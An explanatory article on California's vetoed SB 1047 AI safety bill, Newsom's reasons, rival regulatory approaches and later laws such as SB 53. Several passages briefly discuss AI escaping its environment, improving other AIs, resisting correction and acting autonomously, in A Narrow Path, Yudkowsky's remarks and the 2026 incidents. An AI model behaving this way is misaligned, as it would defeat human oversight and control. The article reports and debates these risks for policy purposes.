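# The SB 1047 veto and the AI news of early October 2024, as recorded in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI #84

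## What SB 1047 required and why Newsom vetoed it

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill concerned frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time and usually among the most expensive to train. It would have required their developers to write, publish and follow a plan for preventing mass casualties and comparable disasters, and to hold back any model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom agreed that California needs safeguards against catastrophe, but he objected to a law that singles out models by the cost and computing power of their training.

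Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, published on Substack. Each issue covers the week's product launches, company news, research and policy, with long quotations and his own verdicts. Mowshowitz's *AI #84* (2024), dated 3 October, has 21 headings and covers the veto in one paragraph, where he refers readers to his full response, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. In that post, published on 1 October, he reproduced the governor's veto message and answered it paragraph by paragraph. Mowshowitz supported the bill, chiefly because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future.

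### How the bill reached the governor

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. In August Wiener amended it heavily on industry advice. Bustamante (2024) noted in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* that the changes included dropping a proposed state Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 votes to 9.

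The official count of the Assembly vote is 48 in favour and 16 against, with members listed by name in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Ghaffary (2024), reporting on the evening of the vote, gave 41 in favour and 9 against, probably because some members added their votes after the first count. The bill went to Newsom on 9 September, according to FastDemocracy's bill history (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

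### Which models and which harms

The version that Newsom received, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027 a model could become one by either of two routes:

- A developer trained it with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of more than $100 million.
- A developer fine-tuned an existing covered model, that is, trained it further on additional data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

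Each route had a compute test and a cost test, and a model had to meet both. Developers estimated the cost themselves, using average cloud-computing prices at the start of the work. The bill also had rules for operators of large computing clusters, which it defined as capable in theory of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations, but real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

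From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two compute thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation. Lowering the compute thresholds would therefore not have extended the bill to models that cost less than those amounts.

Lawyers and policy writers call this design model-based regulation, which binds the developer of a powerful model no matter how the model is later used. The alternative, use-based regulation, binds those who apply AI to a given task, such as hiring or medical care, whatever the model's size. Most of the argument over the veto is about which of the two to choose.

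The duties all referred to "critical harm", which had to be something that a covered model, or a version derived from one, caused or "materially enabled". The definition took in:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
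- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms to public safety of similar gravity.

The bill excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a model that repeated a chemistry textbook created no liability. The second was harm from a larger piece of software that included the model, if the model did not materially add to the danger. The third was harm with no link to the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model. The threshold for harm was high but far below existential risk, and a single attack on a power grid could have met it.

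### What a developer had to do

Before training began, a developer had to have protections in place against theft and misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers with large resources. It also had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run and every copy of the model under its own control. Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its numerical parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. A company that did this therefore did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies, but before publishing it had to take reasonable care over what others might do with the weights.

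SB 1047's central requirement was a safety and security protocol, a written plan for how a developer would test a model and prevent critical harm. The bill listed the topics a protocol had to cover but left most of the content to the developer. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure, explain how the tests allowed for later modifications of the model, and describe the conditions for a full shutdown. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, and the developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact it to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential material. The state's Attorney General could demand the full text. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

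A second group of duties would have applied before a company released a model or used it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, including work in its own business. The company would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. The bill would have prohibited both use and release if an unreasonable risk remained.

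The bill also set duties that lasted as long as a model stayed in use, according to the complete text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Safety incidents were events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on it, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested.

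Only the Attorney General could sue for breaches of these duties. If a breach caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat breach. In deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its safety protocol, how closely it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of rivals. No single factor was decisive, so having a protocol was not enough to clear a company.

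Under the bill, a developer also could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that it was breaking the rules, or punish them for doing so. The same protection applied to warnings that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model fell below the thresholds and the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees for this purpose.

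The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which included people from the open-source community and the AI industry and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The board had to approve the Government Operations Agency's thresholds, audit rules and guidance before they took effect, but it had no role in licensing individual models.

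### Three firms under the bill

A developer that spent $150 million on computing power to train a model from scratch, using more than 10^26 operations, would be subject to every duty above. If it violated them in a way that caused injury, it would face a penalty of up to $15 million the first time and up to $45 million after that, plus any damages a court might award.

A mid-sized developer that spends $60 million on its own model has none of these duties, because the cost is below $100 million. That would be true even if cheap chips let it use more than 10^26 operations, and even if its model were as capable as the large developer's.

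If a start-up spends $2 million fine-tuning the large developer's model, it does not count as a developer under the bill, because its spending is far below the $10 million threshold. It therefore does not have to write a protocol, undergo an audit or report incidents. The large developer's protocol, however, must already cover the risks of later modification, which the bill defines to include fine-tuning.

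The bill is less clear about how far the large developer is responsible for the start-up's version. Several duties extend to "covered model derivatives", but the definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes an ordinary $2 million fine-tune. The drafters may have meant to include everything below the threshold for a new covered model, but a court would have had to decide.

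### The veto message

In his veto message to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) framed the dispute as whether to regulate AI systems by their cost and number of computations or by their actual risks.

Newsom first objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that the bill might hold back innovation that benefits the public. The text of SB 1047 supports him on one point, since its dollar amounts were fixed and the state could not have extended it to a cheap but dangerous model without new legislation. But he gave no example of such a model, and the gap is a better reason to add rules for small models than to leave large ones without any. Those who reacted to the veto argued mainly about whether Newsom meant the objection at all.

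Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He was right that the bill covered models regardless of how they were used, but his description is misleading about who would have had to comply. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under SB 1047, though a use-based law would have regulated that use more. The duties would have applied to the developer, once for the model as a whole, and concerned only harms on the scale of mass casualties or half a billion dollars.

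Newsom also said he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, apparently meaning a study of what the models can do and how fast that is changing. He noted that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was already drafting guidance on national security risks, and that California's own agencies were analysing threats to infrastructure. SB 1047 left room for such findings. It required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and the Government Operations Agency to weigh which models people had identified as likely to cause critical harm. But the bill would have imposed duties at once and allowed the thresholds to change from 2027 as evidence came in, whereas Newsom wanted the evidence first.

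Newsom conceded a great deal in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he called for safety protocols, guardrails put up in advance, and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that states should not regulate risks to national security. A California-only approach "may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing. The veto was therefore not a rejection of state AI law in general, and he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days.

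In a press release the same day, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom named three people to supply the missing evidence: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at the University of California, Berkeley. He asked them to help the state develop "workable guardrails", starting from a scientific analysis of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. By December the three were leading a formal body, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). When Newsom signed a later law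 on frontier models, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) published a statement from all three saying the law moved the state towards the principles in their report.

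## Four views on what the law should do after the veto

Newsom had promised more AI legislation, so within days the debate over SB 1047 turned to what should replace it. The bill's supporters still wanted a law binding the developers of frontier models, while some of its critics wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Other critics asked California to hold back or to legislate in small pieces. A plan Mowshowitz covered the same week would go much further than SB 1047 by forbidding the most powerful systems until people know how to control them.

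### Regulate the developers of the most capable models

The argument for model-based regulation starts from the fact that frontier models are general. Mowshowitz wrote in his response to the veto that people can use a capable general model for almost any purpose, so banning one use leaves the ability in place. A company that offers such a model to the public has little control over what users do with it. If it publishes the weights, it has none, and no rule about permitted uses will stop a hostile government or a terrorist group that runs its own copy.

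No one can take a model back once it is released. Courts can punish misuse afterwards, but Mowshowitz doubted that the threat of punishment would deter enough people, since the fatal mistake might be as simple as giving a powerful model an open-ended goal and access to the internet. He also expected some future models to act on their own, and rules for users would not restrain them. He thought only the developer, who decides whether to build the model and whom to give it to, could hope to prevent a catastrophe "without massive intrusions into everything".

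For lesser harms such as scam calls and deepfakes, Mowshowitz was content in *AI #84* to wait for some trouble and adjust the defences afterwards, because society can repair that kind of damage. His case for early rules therefore depends on the premise that a frontier model could cause irreparable harm, which his post on the veto mostly assumes. For readers who doubt this premise, he argued more practically that a real disaster would probably lead to draconian restrictions, so the industry has its own reasons to avoid one.

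He also thought that use-based rules would cost more. SB 1047 would have required a few large developers to take reasonable care, while rules on uses would fall on every business that deploys AI. Mowshowitz predicted an ever-growing list of things that a business must make its AI do or not do, often in vague or absolute terms, and he expected the start-ups and academics whom SB 1047 exempted to suffer most. His model for this was the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and he saw early signs of it in the other bills that Newsom had signed. One of them, AB 2013, requires anyone who releases a generative AI system to Californians to publish a summary of its training data, including who owns the data and whether copyright protects it. AB 2013 is an imperfect example because it regulates developers rather than uses, but it does reach small firms, since it has no exemption for them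 or for open weights.

Newsom's warning about small models is a problem for this view. Ashwinee Panda, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced, expected harmful capabilities to appear in small models as distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) spreads. Mowshowitz did not dispute Panda's forecast or rebut Newsom's warning. He argued that a law written around small models would be a worse law, because it would probably assess each model by its absolute capabilities, whereas SB 1047 counted only harm that the model itself caused or materially enabled.

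In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted, Wiener called the large AI companies' safety commitments admirable but said that voluntary commitments are "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He said that because Congress was failing to act, the veto left these companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. According to *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM, supporters also worried that without a common rule, a developer that spends money on safety could lose ground to one that cuts corners and reaches the market sooner.

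Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had sponsored the bill, called the veto disappointing but thought the debate had done some good by making developers more aware that they could already be liable if they failed to take reasonable care. He accused many of the bill's opponents of spreading misinformation and dismissed some companies' calls for responsible AI as public relations.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called the final bill imperfect but "a promising first step". He said that an AI industry could not grow large and thrive without the core of the bill, which was meaningful safety policies and a way to check that companies follow them. He welcomed Newsom's agreement on this and promised to look for a consensus the next year. Mowshowitz, who did not believe Newsom's stated reasons, thought Clark was right to be diplomatic.

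### Regulate uses

Newsom wanted rules based on where and how people use AI. Communications of the ACM reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI had also objected that SB 1047 addressed the development of models instead of their harmful uses. In *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, the think tank R Street Institute wrote that American law treats most technologies according to their use, with regulators weighing the costs and benefits of an actual application and stepping in when it creates a provable risk.

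Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, illustrated the idea in *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), a post in his newsletter Understanding AI. He imagined a legislator in 1984 who foresees remote-controlled bombs, hidden cameras and spam, and therefore requires Intel and Motorola to certify that each new computer chip poses no unreasonable risk. The law would fail, Lee argued, because the same image sensor can go into a smartphone or a spy camera, and only the design of the whole device makes the difference. Companies likewise combine an AI model with other components before selling it to consumers, to make a chatbot, a diagnostic tool or a self-driving car. A regulator therefore has to consider whether that product can act in the physical world, who the customers are, and whether a person oversees its decisions. Lee wanted legislators to ask narrower questions,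 such as whether companies' hiring systems discriminate, or whether to allow apps that generate fake nude images of real people.

He acknowledged that rules of this kind could be stricter than SB 1047. A reader commented under the post that rules on finished products may come too late, because open weights are easy to copy, alter and hide, and thieves can steal closed ones. The reader wrote that regulating products is fine if AI will only ever be as dangerous as computer chips, but that the law should treat its components more like fissile material if AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Lee's analogy assumes an answer to the disputed question of how dangerous the component can be.

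Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had made an argument in March 2024 that depends less on analogy. *AI safety is not a model property* claims that the harm in an output usually comes from context the model has no access to. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email asking the recipient to click on a link, perhaps because of an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails.

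Narayanan and Kapoor found the same pattern in other cases. They argued that someone who wants to make a biological weapon can already find information about pathogens online, and that the hard part is obtaining materials, growing the cultures and spreading the result. Most of the questions such a person would ask a model are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. Similarly, a propagandist does not need a model that lies, and can ask for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cited research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

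They concluded from this that most defences belong at the places where attackers use a model's outputs. Email scanners and blacklists of web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Tests of models should give early warning of what attackers can newly do, and outsiders should lead them, because a developer has little incentive to discover a misuse that it cannot prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor did see one possible advantage in closed models, whose owners can look back over hundreds of queries from one account to identify misuse, which is far easier than judging each query as it arrives. They were less impressed by compute thresholds, and thought that policymakers had chosen 10^26 operations rather arbitrarily.

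Their essay is mainly about misuse, and it allows a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. It offers much less on models that cause harm by their own actions, the danger that worried Mowshowitz most. He replied that the ability to cause a catastrophe is "absolutely" a property of the model. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because a developer cannot screen out every bad use of an email writer, but a model that lacks the skill to attack a power grid lacks it in every context. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) had already argued in May that some precautions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the product or its setting, and that blanket statements either way do not help anyone choose.

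### Hold back, or legislate in small pieces

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, celebrated the veto in a letter to readers, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024). He too thought that the law should regulate applications rather than technology, but he mainly objected that SB 1047 would have raised costs without making anyone safer. He called its requirements "security theater" and wanted regulation based on science rather than on science fiction about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). He favoured more research on AI risks and more transparency about models. Ng also called the bill very confusing and hard to comply with. He did not identify the confusing provisions, but the bill's muddled definition of derivative models supports his criticism.

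That definition mattered most to companies that publish open weights. As Lee explained, Meta can add safeguards to its Llama models, but anyone with the weights can remove them by fine-tuning. If the law makes Meta responsible for other people's versions, the company's lawyers may well decide that publishing a large model is too risky. Lee concluded that SB 1047 came close to banning large open models, and that Wiener's approach might have worked if the bill had covered only closed ones.

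Mowshowitz found that suggestion absurd, because it would demand safeguards from companies that control access to their models and exempt those that give up control. He also warned that open models would not escape use-based rules, since anyone who posts weights online makes them available in California. Lee had identified a real drawback of the bill, but his argument relied on the fact that others can strip out the safeguards, which is also the main reason to think open weights are dangerous.

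The California Chamber of Commerce said in its statement on the veto that SB 1047 would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as a global centre for it, but gave no figures or examples (CalChamber, 2024). It asked for clear definitions, consistency with national standards, and advice from computer scientists on what is technically feasible. It also wanted the state to enforce existing law, which already prohibits many of the worst uses of AI. Such enforcement usually comes after the harm, which is a serious limitation if the harm is mass casualties. The Chamber did not oppose all legislation on frontier models, and it offered to work with the Legislature and the governor on the models' safety and transparency.

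Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill for much of the year, set out a more detailed alternative in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the day after the veto. He thought Newsom was wise to reject the bill because it tried to do too much at once. Besides regulating developers, it would have required identity checks on data-centre customers and started a publicly owned computing project. Ball wrote that liability was the only major provision that had received significant public debate.

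But Ball expected use-based regulation to be worse. In its extreme form, the government would write rules for every industrial use of AI while businesses were still finding out what AI is good for. A milder version would make companies assess the impact of any AI they use for "high stakes" decisions. Ball objected that American policymakers stretch such terms to cover almost everything of value, noting that "critical infrastructure" includes casinos and ballparks. He asked readers to imagine filing paperwork with the government each time they wanted to do something novel with a computer. He said businesses seeking California state contracts were already in that position, because a Newsom executive order required them to document all their uses of generative AI.

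Ball proposed considering SB 1047's audits of frontier models, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements separately. He expected a serious effort on any one of them to produce something sensible. These pieces include much of what Mowshowitz valued in the bill, but not its ban on releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Under Ball's approach, the public might learn that a company was about to make a dangerous decision, but the state would gain no new power to stop it.

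Some evidence soon emerged that people on both sides of SB 1047 could agree on smaller measures. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #84* that the case for whistleblower protection seemed overwhelming even for people who dismiss existential risk. By mid-October, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had jointly proposed whistleblower protection and transparency commitments for frontier AI companies. They accepted that the commitments could be voluntary. Mowshowitz praised the whole proposal. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had opposed SB 1047, responded to that praise by accusing most of the AI safety movement of wanting to concentrate AI in a few opaque and unaccountable companies.

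Ball and Mowshowitz also agreed about political allies. After the veto, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about existential risk should join a "popular front" for one large AI bill that also met the demands of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. More than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had supported SB 1047, and according to Ball some of them did not believe in catastrophic risk. Ball urged the safety movement to stay out of any such alliance. He saw the movement's members as mostly pro-science, optimistic about technology and sceptical of heavy state intervention, and he thought the world would be worse off if they gave that up for a general hostility to technology.

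Mowshowitz said he was "110%" with Ball on this. He was willing to compromise with groups that wanted stricter rules on deepfakes or voice clones than he thought ideal, if the bill also dealt with the risks he cared about. He would not support a destructive bill because of the damage it would do to AI.

### Forbid superintelligence for now

*A Narrow Path* (2024) is a plan of about 80 pages by Andrea Miotti, the founder of the non-profit ControlAI, and his co-authors. Its premise is that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, so an attempt to build superintelligence would put humanity at risk of extinction. Where the other proposals began with what a legislature might pass, Miotti and his co-authors asked what would actually prevent that outcome, and divided their answer into three phases:

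- **Phase 0, Safety:** countries immediately adopt laws and institutions that keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
- **Phase 1, Stability:** international institutions keep rivalry between states, or a rogue developer, from undoing those measures.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing:** scientists learn to measure and predict machine intelligence, and engineers use that knowledge to build AI that transforms the economy but stays under human control.

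Phase 0 has four conditions. No AI may improve other AIs, and none may be able to break out of its environment. Developers may not build "unbounded" AIs, and they must limit the general intelligence of their systems so that none can become superhuman at general tasks.

Miotti explained the reasoning later that month on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The conditions on self-improvement and escape protect all the other rules, because a system that can do either could defeat any limits people place on it. An AI is bounded if its developer can state before release what it will and will not be able to do, much as an engineer calculates in advance how much weight a bridge can hold. That is fairly easy for AlphaFold, which only predicts protein structures, and much harder for a general model. The 20-year period allows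 for how slowly governments act, and it also gave the authors a definite test for each measure.

For Phase 1, Miotti wanted an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor the large data centres that advanced AI depends on, which are physical, expensive and fairly easy to find. The interviewer objected that some people would see this as authoritarian control over technology. Miotti replied that people aren't allowed to build nuclear weapons in their backyards either, and that if dangerous AI spread widely, only far more intrusive surveillance could contain it. The nuclear comparison works better for data centres than for algorithms because, as Miotti had said earlier in the interview, algorithms can improve without more computing power.

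*AI #84* reproduces a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to the objection that developers could test a superintelligence carefully before relying on it. He compared the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers test probes extensively on the ground, yet expensive missions still fail, because space differs from the test conditions and nobody can repair the probe after launch. He argued that a superintelligence that went badly wrong would not let people correct it, so they could not recover from the first serious failure. One commenter answered that neural network training is in practice quite robust to mistakes. Mowshowitz thought this was true of making models capable, where developers can tinker until something works, but not of making smarter-than-human systems safe.

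Mowshowitz accepted the plan's premise, and wrote that building superintelligence before people can handle it would probably be "collective suicide". His doubts were about definitions and enforcement. Software engineers were already more productive with AI than without it, so he asked whether Claude and OpenAI's o1 counted as AIs that improve AIs, and at what point copying code from an assistant would become illegal. In his view, existing models were close to being able to escape from a badly protected environment, and some people would release them on purpose. It would also be hard to be confident that an AI with outside tools would stay bounded. Someone would have to define general intelligence, measure it and enforce the limit. He considered the plan very far from a model bill.

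On the podcast, Miotti addressed the first of these problems with the idea of "found systems", meaning AI that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. The plan would forbid using found systems to improve other found systems. Miotti said it would stop GPT-4 from contributing considerably to the development of GPT-5, but would let a company use AI to transcribe a meeting about that work. Courts would settle the cases in between. The definition exempts ordinary software but covers every modern language model, so the coding assistants Mowshowitz asked about remain among the hard cases.

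Despite these doubts, Mowshowitz thought that critics should offer more than complaints about licences or global government. He asked them to endorse one of three claims: that building superintelligence under current conditions will turn out fine, that nobody will build it under anything like current conditions, or that the world must do almost anything to prevent it. Anyone who rejected the first two would have to discuss how to prevent it and what to sacrifice to do so. They could show that the plan was insufficient, unnecessary or unworkable, or propose something less onerous. Those who thought it too early to judge should want to keep their options open. He did not ask any legislature to enact *A Narrow Path*, and said everyone involved understood that doing so would be premature.

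## Where the views part, and what has happened since

Many of these arguments relied on guesses about Newsom's motives and what kind of law would come next. Events in the two years since have tested some of those guesses, starting with the suspicion that Newsom had not given his real reason for the veto.

### Newsom's sincerity

Weeks before the veto, Newsom had warned that SB 1047 could have a "chilling effect", which Mowshowitz took to mean an effect on small companies. In his veto message, Newsom then complained that the bill did not cover smaller models. Mowshowitz could not reconcile the two positions, and he did not believe a broader bill would have had a better chance. He suspected Newsom was worried about innovation, had given in to lobbying, or was thinking of his presidential ambitions.

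The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California believed the stated reason. She accepted that there were reasonable arguments against the bill, but said this was not one of them, because exempting cheap models keeps barriers low for start-ups. She blamed lobbyists for the veto. Michael Cohen, another sceptic whom Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any stage that the bill did not go far enough. In KQED's *California Blinks*, Wiener said that the governor's office did not engage with his while the bill was going through the Legislature, which supports Cohen's point. But this is weak evidence of bad faith, because governors often stay out of a bill until it reaches their desk.

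Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the U.S. House, added to the confusion by thanking Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate AI instead of big tech. She praised him for protecting small firms, but his veto message had criticized the bill for leaving them out. Her statement is better evidence of how Newsom's allies understood the veto than of what he believed.

Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave KQED a less cynical explanation. Few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the AI industry, and many people in the industry were calling it dangerous, so a veto may have seemed safer.

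Dean Ball was the only person Mowshowitz could find who took even part of the message at face value. Ball believed Newsom really intended to regulate AI further. That is compatible with the sceptics' view, because a governor can want more regulation and still give a false reason for rejecting a particular bill.

Later events support Ball's view of the intention and the sceptics' view of the reason. The three advisers Newsom had asked for expert advice delivered their report in 2025. That July, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener used their recommendations to turn another of his bills, SB 53, into a disclosure measure for the largest AI companies. Newsom signed it that September.

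But SB 53 also has a size threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. SB 1047 also set a minimum training cost, while SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 therefore applies to SB 53 at least as strongly.

The larger difference is in what the two bills require. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as SB 1047 would have done. It has no general duty of reasonable care, no requirement to be able to shut a model down, and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Its penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first violation that caused harm.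 Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 had lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. Newsom accepted a similarly narrow scope once the duties were lighter, so SB 1047's scope was probably not the main obstacle.

In his post on the veto, Mowshowitz wrote that Newsom might change his position if, among other possibilities, an AI incident changed his political incentives. Something close to this happened in September 2026, when Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted on their own. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047. Newsom also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according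 to Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. By mid-November, his office had announced the next steps towards mandatory standards in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

A cynic can say that Newsom changed his position when the politics changed, but his defenders can answer that he had always asked for evidence first and that the incidents were evidence.

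### What the bill would have cost the industry

Ng, the California Chamber of Commerce and others had said SB 1047 would damage innovation. Mowshowitz proposed checking this claim against share prices. If investors thought the bill would seriously harm AI companies, the companies' shares should have risen whenever the bill became less likely to pass.

On 17 September 2024, around the time of Newsom's "chilling effect" remarks, the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent. Mowshowitz found that the day did not stand out on share-price charts. Newsom announced the veto on a Sunday, and share prices did not move much when the stock market opened on Monday either. Mowshowitz concluded that the bill could not have had a substantial effect on the AI industry as a whole.

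The test is good evidence that the bill would not have been a disaster for Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, but poor evidence that it would not have had a moderate cost. When the bill's chances fell by 26 points, a company's share price should have risen by about a quarter of the percentage of its value that the bill would have cost it. If the bill would have cost Nvidia 20 percent of its value, the shares would have jumped by about 5 percent, which an observer might well notice. If it would have cost 4 percent, they would have risen by about 1 percent, and Nvidia's shares often move by more than that for no clear reason.

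It also assumes that stock-market investors learned the news when Polymarket did. Ball thought the veto had been obvious to anyone paying attention after Newsom's remarks, and that the prediction markets were slow, perhaps because too few people traded on them. Mowshowitz asked why, in that case, the people who knew had not bet on a veto for an easy profit. Investors were also worried that Monday about Spruce Pine, a North Carolina town that supplies quartz for making semiconductors, and bad news about chips could have hidden a small gain from the veto.

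Mowshowitz chose Nvidia as the best single indicator because the other companies had mixed interests. Google and Microsoft might even gain from a law that burdened a few large developers, and Meta's shareholders might be glad if it gave up open weights. But any large drop in AI progress would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sells chips everywhere, though, so it would have lost little if SB 1047 had driven developers from California to Texas, while the Chamber's fear for California's position would have come true. Share prices also would not reflect harm to academics or unlisted start-ups.

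The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, ran a new poll on SB 1047 with Ball, who helped make the wording more neutral. The poll varied the order in which people heard the arguments. Mowshowitz reported that 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, with majorities of Democrats (68 percent), independents (58 percent) and Republicans (53 percent) in favour. The institute's previous poll had found 59 percent for and 20 percent against, so its earlier wording had made little difference.

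The poll is more convincing because an opponent of the bill worked on it. But most voters had not thought much about SB 1047, and Mowshowitz accepted that they might not care much either. Ball added that voters' preferences do not determine whether a bill is good. He also suspected that Newsom had timed the veto to coincide with a San Francisco 49ers football game, when few people would notice. Mowshowitz thought the bill's popularity explained the timing, since a governor who wanted to reassure a nervous industry would have had every reason to publicize the veto.

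### Use-based rules since the veto

Samuel Hammond, an economist who shared Mowshowitz and Ball's fear of use-based rules, predicted that California's next attempt would be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell". The next major attempt was SB 53, which regulates frontier model developers and is milder than SB 1047.

Use-based rules did grow alongside it. Some of the bills Newsom had signed in 2024 were already of this kind, and Mowshowitz listed them. AB 3030 requires health care providers to tell patients when generative AI has written certain messages about their care. AB 2602 makes some contracts over a performer's digital replica unenforceable if they do not reasonably describe how the other party will use it. These narrow rules about disclosure and consent are very different from the paperwork Ball had described for every new use of a computer.

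California's rules on automated decisions come closer to what he feared. The state's privacy regulator completed them in September 2025, and they cover businesses that use such technology for significant decisions about people, such as hiring. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the main requirements, so there is little evidence yet of what these will cost. Newsom added more workplace rules in September 2026. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), his office's announcement, calls them first-in-the-nation protections for workers.

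Elsewhere, governments that had chosen broad use-based laws began to hesitate. Colorado passed a general AI law in 2024 and postponed it in 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses. These delays suggest that the rules were as burdensome as Mowshowitz and Ball expected, but also that governments can respond to complaints before the rules cause damage.

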